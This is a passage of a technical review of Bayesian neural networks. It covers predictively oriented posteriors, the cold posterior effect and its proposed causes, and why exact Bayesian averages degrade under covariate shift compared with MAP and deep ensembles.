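The main theorem of McLatchie and colleagues assumes independent observations and some regularity conditions. If some mixture beats every individual model in the class, the new posterior predicts better than a standard one, and its expected divergence from the truth exceeds that of the best mixture by at most a term of order log(n)/√n, where n is the number of observations. If a mixture reproduces the true process exactly, the predictions converge to the truth. If the class is well-specified, the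 new posterior predicts worse than standard methods by at most a term of about the same size. McLatchie and colleagues also prove that when some mixture is exactly right, the posterior itself converges to the best set of weights and stays spread out however much data arrive.

In one of their examples, the inputs are points in a square divided into four quadrants. Labels are always 0 in the top left and always 1 in the bottom right, and a fair coin decides them in the other two. The model is logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary and makes the probability of label 1 rise smoothly across it. The best single boundary is the diagonal. By calculation, its expected log loss is about 0.47, and it gives some of the coin-toss points a probability of about 90% for one label. A mixture of one steep vertical boundary and one steep horizontal boundary can get arbitrarily close to a loss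 of 0.35, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. The two boundaries favor the same label in the top left and bottom right and opposite labels in the other quadrants, where their average is one half. With 1,000 points, the Bayesian posterior concentrated on a single boundary, while the predictively oriented posterior came close to the right mixture.

The mixture is harder to interpret in real data. McLatchie and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts and found two peaks in the posterior for the effect of distance, which they suggest could be two groups of golfers. But a mixture of two success probabilities is another success probability, so a single curve of a different shape would explain the putts equally well. The gain in prediction is clearer. They used a regression with 21 parameters to predict redshift, which has a long tail of high values, for about 78,000 galaxies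 and quasars. The Bayesian intervals were too narrow above the 90% level, and the new posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss.

### What these posteriors cost

The predictively oriented posterior has no explicit formula, and updating it with a new observation requires going back to the old ones. McLatchie and colleagues first computed it by simulating a set of interacting parameter values, called particles. They found this demanding, with several settings to tune by hand. A naive version is infeasible for models with many parameters.

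McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, offer a simpler route. They treat m parameter values as one large parameter, whose density with log loss is proportional to

prior(θ₁) × … × prior(θₘ) × Πᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ p_θⱼ(xᵢ)]^α, with α = mλ/n.

The approximation is a tempered posterior for an equal mixture of m members, which is close to what Minka recommended. We can evaluate it at any given point, so standard sampling software can handle it. It adds an error of order 1/m to the bound on predictions.

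They tested the new posterior on crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. With 16 particles, it predicted left-out regions significantly better than the Bayesian posterior and took about as long to compute. With 256 particles, a general-purpose sampler needed about four hours for 4,000 draws, and a specialised one needed about two minutes. Each particle still adds more quantities to sample, which would be a serious burden for a neural network with millions of weights. The theory also leaves out covariates, so it does not yet cover models that predict an output from an input, although some of the applications use such models.

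### Mixtures on unfamiliar data

All these results concern data from the training distribution. Minka's test points and the galaxies in the redshift study come from the same source as the training data, and the theorems compare predictions with the process that generated the sample. None of the results shows that averaging fails on unfamiliar data or that a better mixture would succeed on it.

Suppose we fit straight lines to y = x² between 0 and 1, and the observations have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any mixture of straight lines has a straight line as its mean, so a mixture can widen the error bars but cannot make the mean prediction bend. If we choose a Gaussian distribution over lines to minimise log loss on the training inputs, the predictive standard deviation at x = 2 rises from 0.30 to about 0.44, but the mean prediction there is still off by 2.17. The error falls from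 about seven standard deviations to about five, which still leaves the prediction badly overconfident. The weights reflect only the small misfit between 0 and 1, so they do not account for the large misfit further out.

A mixture that describes the past well may not have the right weights for the future. McLatchie and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate dropped from 0.25 to 0.20 partway through, as it might in a lockdown, and fitted a model that assumes a constant rate. The Bayesian posterior concentrated on one compromise value. The predictively oriented posterior had two peaks, one for each period, and was less overconfident in describing the observed infections. But a forecast for the following month should use only the later rate, while the mixture still gives weight to the earlier one.

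A better mixture helps on unfamiliar inputs only if the weights that work well on the training inputs also work well on the new ones, or if the members' predictions differ more where their errors are larger. The quadrant example meets the first condition if the same rule holds outside the square. Where training and test inputs overlap, one could choose the mixture for the test inputs by weighting the training losses by the density ratio, as in the last section. Without overlap, establishing either condition requires an assumption about the true process.

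Averaging can also fail on such inputs without collapsing onto one member. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging Under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian averages of neural networks can do worse under covariate shift than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They trace this to directions in parameter space along which the posterior does not narrow at all.

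## Are neural networks misspecified? The evidence from cold posteriors

The first premise of the argument is that the model class lacks the true process. Nobody can check this directly for a network that classifies photographs, because nobody knows the true probability of each label, but there is an indirect test. If the true parameters were drawn at random from the prior, the Bayesian average would have the lowest possible expected log loss, averaged over such draws. So if distorting the posterior reliably improves predictions, something is probably wrong with the prior, the model class or the computation.

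### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, distorted the posterior by raising it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T),

where w is the network's weights, D the training data and T a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which counts every training example 1/T times and also narrows the prior. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. Other researchers raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T. With a Gaussian prior the two versions differ only in the prior's variance, and Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, found the same effect with both.

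Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their sampler works like ordinary training with added noise, which keeps the weights moving instead of settling at one point. Ideally, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled this way. At T = 1 this average classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and log loss both improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average did better than the single network. They found the same pattern in a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, which was right 82% of the time at T = 1 and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

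Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They pointed out that several earlier papers had used cold posteriors, one because of a programming mistake. They also said they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

They first suspected that the effect came from errors in computing the posterior. To test this, they generated data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so an accurate sampler would predict best on average at T = 1. Theirs did, and its results closely matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method without the sampler's bias. On CIFAR-10, the effect persisted with larger batches of training images, which make the sampler less noisy. They concluded that the problem was probably in the prior or the likelihood, and their experiments pointed more towards the prior.

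### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to the likelihood. CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images, and one of the data set's creators then checked every label. Aitchison models this by supposing that S people label each image independently and that the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network gives probability p to one person choosing a label, it gives probability p^S to all S people choosing it. The standard likelihood uses p, as if only one person had labelled the image, and a temperature of 1/S raises this to p^S. The match is not exact, because standard training ignores the information in the rejected images.

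Suppose that three people independently label a certain kind of blurry picture, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" otherwise. All three choose "cat" with probability 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.008. They disagree about the remaining 48% of these pictures, which are left out of the data set. Of the pictures that are kept, 98.5% are labeled "cat".

Aitchison tested the theory on CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. He trained on these images and tested on the usual training images. Cooling helped a great deal when he used one label per image, but far less when he used all 50. The setup nearly guarantees this result, since 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger. Aitchison accepts this, but replies that a Bayesian should use all the data, and that doing so mostly removes the benefit of cooling.

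His other tests are less open to this objection. He took a collection of galaxy images classified by volunteers and compared the 12,500 images the volunteers agreed on most with 12,500 chosen at random. Cooling changed the test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the first set, but by only about 20% on the second. As he added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels, the effect shrank and eventually reversed. He argues that a bad prior over weights would not explain this, because if the prior were the cause, label noise should make little difference.

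### Data augmentation

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their images, such as mirror images and shifted crops. Wenzel and colleagues used this technique, called data augmentation, on CIFAR-10. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without it. They also tried batch normalisation and filter response normalisation, two ways of rescaling the signals inside the network. Batch normalisation uses statistics from a whole batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. Filter response normalisation uses statistics from each image alone.

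| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation they used. Wenzel and colleagues had also tried a network without augmentation or batch normalisation. Cooling raised its accuracy slightly, from 87.1% at T = 1 to 87.8% at about T = 0.02, but log loss was almost equal, and they called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Both groups therefore found that most of the benefit of cooling disappeared without augmentation.

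Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Without augmentation and at T = 1, the Bayesian average classified a mean of 89.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly over three independent runs, compared with 83.4% for a single ordinarily trained network and 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures the team tried, which ranged from 0.03 to 10. No one can prove that such a sampler has explored the whole posterior, but separate runs made very similar predictions for most test examples.

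The two groups' comparisons with ordinary training therefore differ partly because augmentation makes a single network so much more accurate. The Bayesian average at T = 1 is more accurate than a single network when neither method uses augmentation, but less accurate when both do. Cooling with augmentation is still attractive to someone who only wants accuracy, because it reached 91.1%, which was higher than the near-exact average without augmentation.

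Kapoor and colleagues worked out why augmentation makes cooling useful. Suppose there are K altered versions of each image and the sampler picks one at random each time. In the long run, it samples from

p(w) × Πᵢ Πₖ p(yᵢ | version k of xᵢ, w)^(1/K).

Each of the K versions of an image counts as only 1/K of an observation. If the network treats the versions as unrelated images, the result is a posterior with a temperature of K, and setting T = 1/K cancels this effect. If the versions are practically identical, the K fractions add up to one observation and no correction is needed. The right temperature should therefore usually lie between 1/K and 1, and be lower when the augmentation is more varied. Their experiments mostly matched this prediction. Log loss was lowest at T = 1 for simple flips, at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.1 for crops, and at 0.0001 or below for a very diverse set of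 alterations.

### Labels with almost no noise

In Kapoor and colleagues' view, augmentation and curation both result in a model that assumes too much noise in the labels. A standard classifier has no equivalent of the noise variance that users can set in a regression model.

They illustrate this with a calculation like the one for the coin, where one head raised the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3 under a flat prior. Suppose there are C classes and, before seeing the label of a training image, the learner considers every set of class probabilities equally likely. After one label, the expected probability of that class is 2/(C + 1), which is only about 2% with 100 classes. If the label counts 1/T times, it is

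(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T),

or 50.5% at T = 0.01. The calculation exaggerates the problem for real networks, whose priors are not flat in this sense. In the near-exact samples of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, individual networks often gave the correct label of a test image a probability close to 0 or 1, so they did not lack confidence.

As an alternative to cooling, Kapoor and colleagues used a model that favours confident predictions on the training images, whatever the class. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard model was most accurate at T = 0.001, while the new model was about equally accurate at all temperatures, including T = 1. Changing the model's assumptions can therefore replace cooling, at least on this data set. Nabarro and colleagues had earlier used a proper likelihood for augmented data and still found a cold posterior effect. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a likelihood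 can be valid and still describe the labels badly.

### Priors and underfitting

The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from this prior and found that a typical one assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, so the prior does not match what people believe about photographs. But changing its variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) that heavier-tailed priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks. In ResNets, priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved classification but slightly increased the effect, so a better prior does not always reduce the need for cooling.

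The same problem may go unnoticed in ordinary training. Aitchison removed batch normalisation from a ResNet-18, computed only a MAP estimate, and found that raising the likelihood to a higher power still helped a lot. This has the same effect as reducing weight decay, and he notes that people usually get the best results with less weight decay than a sensible prior implies.

The cold posterior effect may have no single cause. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues reproduced it with each of those three factors alone. Kapoor and colleagues agree that it can have several causes, but argue that all three factors act through the label noise the model assumes, and that augmentation explains most practical cases. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that curation explains only part of the effect.

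*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, looks for what these cases have in common. Let η be the power on the likelihood. As η rises, probability moves towards weights that fit the training data better, so the members' average training loss always falls:

d/dη (average training loss) = −(variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior) ≤ 0.

If the test loss also falls as η rises above 1, another posterior does better on both training and test data. The thesis calls this underfitting and concludes that the cold posterior effect occurs only when there is underfitting. This result follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't identify the cause of the underfitting, but it is useful because it separates misspecification from underfitting. Misspecification can make a Bayesian learner underfit or overfit, and cooling helps only when the learner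 underfits.

### Powers above and below one

SafeBayes, the earlier remedy for misspecification, uses a power below 1, while cold posteriors use a power above 1. If both correct for misspecification, it seems odd that they work in opposite directions.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Recall the learner who assumes that data have a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². With a flat prior and a power η on the likelihood, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 1/√(ηn), but the estimate actually varies by σ/√n from sample to sample. The two are equal when

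η = 1/σ².

If σ is 3, the learner assumes too little noise and the right power is 1/9. If σ is 1/2, the learner assumes too much noise and the right power is 4.

The same reasoning fits the main examples. In Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial problem, the best-fitting model assumes half the actual noise variance of the noisy points. This suggests a power of about 1/2 for those points, and SafeBayes chose about 0.4. Image benchmarks have the opposite problem, because their labels are cleaner than the model expects. Aitchison's experiment supports this account, since adding label errors removed the advantage of cooling. Kapoor and colleagues also cite Adlam and colleagues, who found a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression with exact inference when the model misjudged the noise.

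The best power also depends on the strength of the prior. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) analyses a model of data generation simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, the best power is below 1 when the prior is weak and above 1 when it is strong. The paper reports the same shift in a Bayesian version of a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce data like its training examples. A strong prior keeps the model from fitting the data closely, and a higher power compensates for that.

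### Work since 2025

The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had completely explained the effect. Research from 2025 and 2026 has not identified a single cause either, but it adds cases in which cooling helps for different reasons.

*Priors Matter* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, where a program starts with very little data and the prior has more influence. The program was run 50 times at each of five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games, and on average it did clearly better at lower temperatures.

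*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) returns to errors in computing the posterior as an explanation for why cooling helps. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior as if the parameters were independent. For Gaussian posteriors, this can make predictions too uncertain, and a suitable cold temperature makes them match those of the exact posterior. In this case, cooling corrects an error in the approximation, so it can help even if the model is correctly specified.

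Better sampling does not always replace cooling, however. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) compares a new sampler with an older one on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures. The new sampler did better at every temperature, which suggests that the gains from better sampling and from cooling are largely independent.

### Evidence about the model class

The effect is weak evidence for premise 1, because a wrong prior can produce it even when the model class contains the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The learner's model class includes every possible bias, but its Beta(50, 50) prior is strongly concentrated around 1/2. After 18 heads in 20 tosses, ordinary updating gives a forecast of 68/120, or 0.57. If each toss counts ten times, the forecast is 230/300, or 0.77, much closer to 0.9.

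The best-supported explanations for image classifiers are similar. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their alternative model can be read as the standard likelihood with a different prior, which would make the original fault prior misspecification. Curation does not show a gap in the model class either. In the example of the blurry pictures, a network can turn 80% into 98.5% by tripling its final outputs before they are converted to probabilities. The standard likelihood leaves out the probability that the labellers would agree at all. That factor does not depend on which label they chose, and it works like a prior in favour of confident predictions.

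Wenzel and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and found that larger ones needed lower temperatures. A larger network can represent more functions, so its class should be closer to the truth. If the cold posterior effect reflected the distance between the class and the truth, it should therefore shrink as networks get larger. It grows instead, which also suggests a problem with how the prior spreads its weight over those functions.

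These results do not show that networks are well-specified. A model class can be badly wrong and still show no cold posterior effect, because raising the likelihood to a power does not change which member of the class fits best. With enough data, the straight line fitted earlier to y = x² and its large error at x = 2 would be the same at every fixed temperature. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance when several conditions hold, including a large sample.

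The main experiments also measure accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about failures on unfamiliar inputs. In one exception, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits with added random noise. All the methods did about equally well on clean digits, but as the noise increased, the Bayesian average at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than an ordinary network. Cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap.

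## Bayesian neural networks that fail although the model contains a good answer

The loss of accuracy on noisy digits is part of a wider pattern. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* also reports tests on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions added at five strengths. The networks were trained only on clean images.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images (average) |
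|---|---|---|
| Near-exact Bayesian average (Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single ordinarily trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Cheaper, less exact sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On corrupted images, the Bayesian average was no longer better than a single network, and two cruder approximations to the same average did six to eight points better than the near-exact version. In *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, a talk about this work, Wilson explains that he and his co-authors were surprised because Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the model, so people expect them to make more reasonable predictions on inputs far from the training data.

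In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov et al. try to explain the result. In their leading example, pixelation, the Bayesian average classified 44% of the images correctly at the strongest level, while a MAP network classified 69% correctly.

### The experiments

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation that Izmailov et al. used small networks for their new experiments. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other was convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the image. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, without data augmentation. For comparison, they trained a MAP network and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They drew 90 samples from each posterior, and a check with up to 1,200 samples gave similar accuracies.

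Some of the test images were corrupted versions of the originals. Others came from a different source: photographs of house numbers (SVHN) for the digit classifiers, and another collection of photographs (STL-10) for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The fully connected network gave these results on digits:

| Test digits | MAP | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
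| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% |

With the convolutional network, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On house numbers, the Bayesian averages scored nearly 20 points below both MAP and the ensemble. The Bayesian averages were most competitive when the digits were shifted, rotated or sheared. On STL-10 they beat MAP, though not the ensemble. How badly they do therefore depends on the kind of change in the data as well as its size.

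### A pixel that is always black

In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a pixel is always zero, its weight has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood is the same for every value of that weight. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the posterior distribution of this weight is the same as its prior, however many training images there are.

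A model with a single uncertain weight w shows what happens next. Let x be an ordinary feature and z the corner pixel, and let the model predict

x + max(0, wz).

The max function is a ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the correct output is always x and w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In training z = 0, so every value of w gives perfect predictions and the posterior for w equals the prior. The MAP estimate is w = 0, where the prior density is highest.

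Now a test image arrives with z = 3. MAP predicts x, which is correct. A model with w drawn from the posterior is correct half of the time, when w is negative, and otherwise predicts too high a value, by 2.4 on average. The Bayesian average is therefore

x + 3/√(2π) ≈ x + 1.2.

The error grows in proportion to z, and more training data with a black corner would not reduce it.

Without the ReLU, the model would predict x + wz, the positive and negative errors would cancel, and the average prediction would be exactly x, with a standard deviation of 3. Izmailov et al. show that in Bayesian linear regression the mean prediction always equals the MAP prediction, so a shift of this kind affects only the error bars there.

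In a real network, each weight is small, but there are many of them. With a prior variance of 1/100, as in the MNIST experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 3 on 100 always-black pixels adds a random input with a standard deviation of 3 to every hidden unit.

This also explains why cooling the posterior helped with noisy digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the standard deviation of w falls from 1 to 0.1 and the error from 1.2 to 0.12. Cooling works only through the prior here, because a constant likelihood stays constant when raised to a power. In the experiments, however, a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise, reduced it on brightened and striped digits, and made little difference on average.

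### Linear dependencies

Few data sets have many pixels that are always black, but the same problem arises when pixels vary together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. If noise makes the pixels unequal, the network multiplies the difference between them by a random number.

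The general result covers any linear relation that holds for all training inputs,

c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀,

with constants scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let each hidden unit in the first layer have weights w₁, …, wₘ and a bias b, all with independent Gaussian priors of variance α². Then the combination

c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b

has the same distribution after training as before, with mean 0 and variance α². MAP sets it to zero. If a test input breaks the relation, the Bayesian average depends on how far the two sides differ, while MAP ignores the difference.

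A convolutional network uses the same filter weights at every position in the image, so a corner pixel has no weights of its own. The result therefore applies to small patches. If every patch of every training image satisfies the same linear relation, the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution. Shifting a digit sideways hardly changes its patches, and convolutional Bayesian networks coped well with shifted digits. Noise breaks the relations between neighbouring pixels, and it harmed the networks' performance far more.

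Izmailov et al. tested this explanation. They ordered the directions in MNIST image space by how much the training images varied along each. Along the directions with the least variation, the sampled weights almost exactly followed the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions barely affected MAP but badly degraded the Bayesian average. Adding noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

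The explanation also predicts failures without any shift if the training set is very small, because such a set leaves many directions unexplored. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average was right 53.4% of the time and MAP 66.4%. With 100 digits, accuracy was 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000, both methods were right about 90% of the time.

These tests used digits. It is less certain that linear dependencies account for the whole 25-point gap on pixelated photographs.

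### Too little concentration

Izmailov et al. call this problem "orthogonal" to the failures of averaging that Minka and Masegosa studied. Those failures arise when the posterior contracts in a model class that lacks a reasonable solution. They argue that the class here must contain a reasonable solution, because MAP found one, and that the problem arises because the posterior does not contract enough.

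The success of MAP does not show that the class contains the true process, since a network that misclassifies 31% of pixelated images is still far from that process. But MAP and the Bayesian average use the same class, so a gap in the class cannot by itself explain why the Bayesian average does so much worse. The second premise of the argument from misspecification does not describe this failure either, because the theorems behind it assume that one parameter value fits best, whereas every value of the corner weight fits the training data equally well.

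This failure resembles prior misspecification in that the class contains a good answer but the prior favours others. An independent Gaussian prior gives a corner pixel the same chance of mattering as a central one, which is implausible for handwritten digits. But prior misspecification, as an earlier section defined it, disappears with more data, and here only images with bright corners would correct the corner weights, however many ordinary digits were added. The prior is harmless for the training distribution but bad for a wider range of inputs.

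The measured probabilities do not give much support to the argument that the Bayesian average is right to be unsure because the training data do not show what a bright corner means. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had a much worse log loss than the deep ensemble. At the strongest level of pixelation, it was worse than a single MAP network, both in log loss and in how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Izmailov et al. add that good uncertainty estimates should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is slightly unusual but still easy to recognise.

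### A prior based on the training images

If the prior is at fault, changing it should help. Izmailov et al. proposed a prior called EmpCov (for "empirical covariance"), which gives the weights of the first layer a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the weights have prior variance αv + ε. Always-black pixels therefore get weights with variance ε. With ε = 0.0001, the error in the one-weight example would fall from 1.2 to 0.012. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

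EmpCov raised the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It also helped the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian average became competitive with deep ensembles. Only the prior had changed, so the original prior must have caused much of the lost accuracy. Standard priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem.

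EmpCov did not help the convolutional network much with brightened or foggy digits. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to every output of that filter. If the resulting outputs are all negative, the ReLU sets them to zero and the network loses the filter's information. Izmailov et al. designed a second prior that keeps these sums small. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but not on digits with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average with EmpCov was still worse than MAP.

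Each of these priors encodes an assumption about future inputs. The EmpCov prior in effect treats whatever did not vary in training as irrelevant. That is sensible for specks of noise, but if the corners of new images carried information, a network with this prior would largely ignore it, as MAP does.

### Why ensembles escape

A deep ensemble averages several MAP-like networks. Weight decay pushes the corner weights towards zero in each of them, so their average is also insensitive to the corners. Even without weight decay, networks stayed fairly accurate on corrupted digits, because training normally starts from small random weights and doesn't change the corner weights. When Izmailov et al. started training from larger weights, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

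Other popular approximations have similar protection. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights visited late in ordinary training, after weight decay has shrunk the unused combinations. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network in roughly the MAP way and applies dropout during prediction as well as training.

Mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent, avoids this failure for a different reason. In the example of two pixels that are always equal, the data determine w₁ + w₂ precisely but do not constrain w₁ − w₂. An approximation with independent weights can make the sum precise only by making each weight precise, which also narrows the distribution of the difference. On noisy digits this method reached 62.5% accuracy, between the 43.2% of the near-exact average and the 70.6% of MAP. On brightened digits it reached 68.9%, higher than both. It does not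 help with always-black pixels, however, because the posterior for those weights is independent of the other weights, so the approximation can reproduce it.

These methods therefore do well under shift partly because they approximate the posterior badly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* hints at the same pattern among samplers. The sampler whose predictions were closest to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 76.4% of corrupted images correctly, and a cruder one 78.8%. So the good performance of approximate methods on unfamiliar data is poor evidence that averaging over the true posterior would work.

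*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) instead describes ensembles as Bayesian averages under a prior learned from the data. Suppose we choose a prior that makes the training data as probable as possible, with no restriction on its form. Such a prior puts all its weight on parameter settings with the highest possible likelihood. Because these settings are equally likely to produce the data, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of networks that all reach the maximum likelihood is an average over one such posterior, so it is exactly Bayesian in this sense.

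This fits the view that the usual prior is the problem, but it does not explain why ensembles resist corruption. In the one-weight example, every value of w has the maximum likelihood, so a prior that scatters w widely meets this criterion as well as one that sets w to zero. Ensembles avoid the scatter because of weight decay and small starting weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not determine which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates.

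### When all the networks share a mistake

Averaging the networks' predictions shows uncertainty only where those predictions differ. In the blood-test example, every network that fits the training data well may rely on effects of age such as hormone levels. The networks would then all classify a healthy older man as sick, and the averaged prediction would be as confident as the individual ones. A prior that discouraged the use of these cues could help, but the same preference could often be added to ordinary training as a penalty, so the averaging itself might add little.

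In an experiment relevant to this objection, Izmailov et al. altered the training digits so that ten pixels revealed the correct class, then tested on digits without this cue.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian average, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian average, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

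Averaging ten fully connected networks improved neither accuracy nor log loss, as expected if all ten made nearly the same mistakes. Averaging convolutional networks raised accuracy by 24 points, so those networks must have made different mistakes. The objection therefore holds for only some networks, and one could not tell which from their accuracy on the training distribution. EmpCov did not help because the ten pixels vary widely in training, so the prior allows them large weights.

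Other evidence suggests that disagreement matters less than people often assume. Abe and colleagues, cited by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty estimates. On this account, ensembles are better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate.

### Later benchmarks

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that matter in practice. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues tested many approximate methods on six data sets with real shifts. In one task, the network estimates the wealth of African communities from satellite images. Combining several independently trained approximations generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin.

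The exception was fine-tuning large language models, where ensembles did poorly. A variational method applied only to the last layer was much more accurate, and SWAG was the best calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which may have left the ensemble members too similar to correct one another's errors.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles whose members are approximate Bayesian networks. The Bayesian ensembles did better on out-of-distribution data, but the ordinary ensembles consistently did better on familiar data once they were large enough. This reverses the pattern in the near-exact experiments, where the Bayesian average did better on familiar images and worse on corrupted ones.

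Sørensen, Richter and colleagues also found evidence for averaging under shift in a benchmark, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026). They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in brain and muscle recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, on animals from other laboratories and on rats. They compared nine methods on two kinds of network, using macro F1, a score that gives each sleep stage equal weight. For one network, the best method raised the score from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar recordings and from 76.0 to 82.5 on average across the five unfamiliar groups. For the other, the gains were 1.4 and 2.6 points. Rescaling the confidence of a single network achieved very little of the improvement in log loss.

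The unfamiliar groups were small, with 4 to 28 recordings each. The uncertainty estimates became better at separating unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones, but not at finding the moments on which human experts disagreed.

These results do not contradict Izmailov et al., because Sørensen and colleagues did not use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Most of their methods start from a MAP solution, and the deep ensemble consists of such solutions, so the protection described above could apply here too. The benchmark shows that averaging several good networks can help under natural shifts, but not how the exact Bayesian average would have performed.

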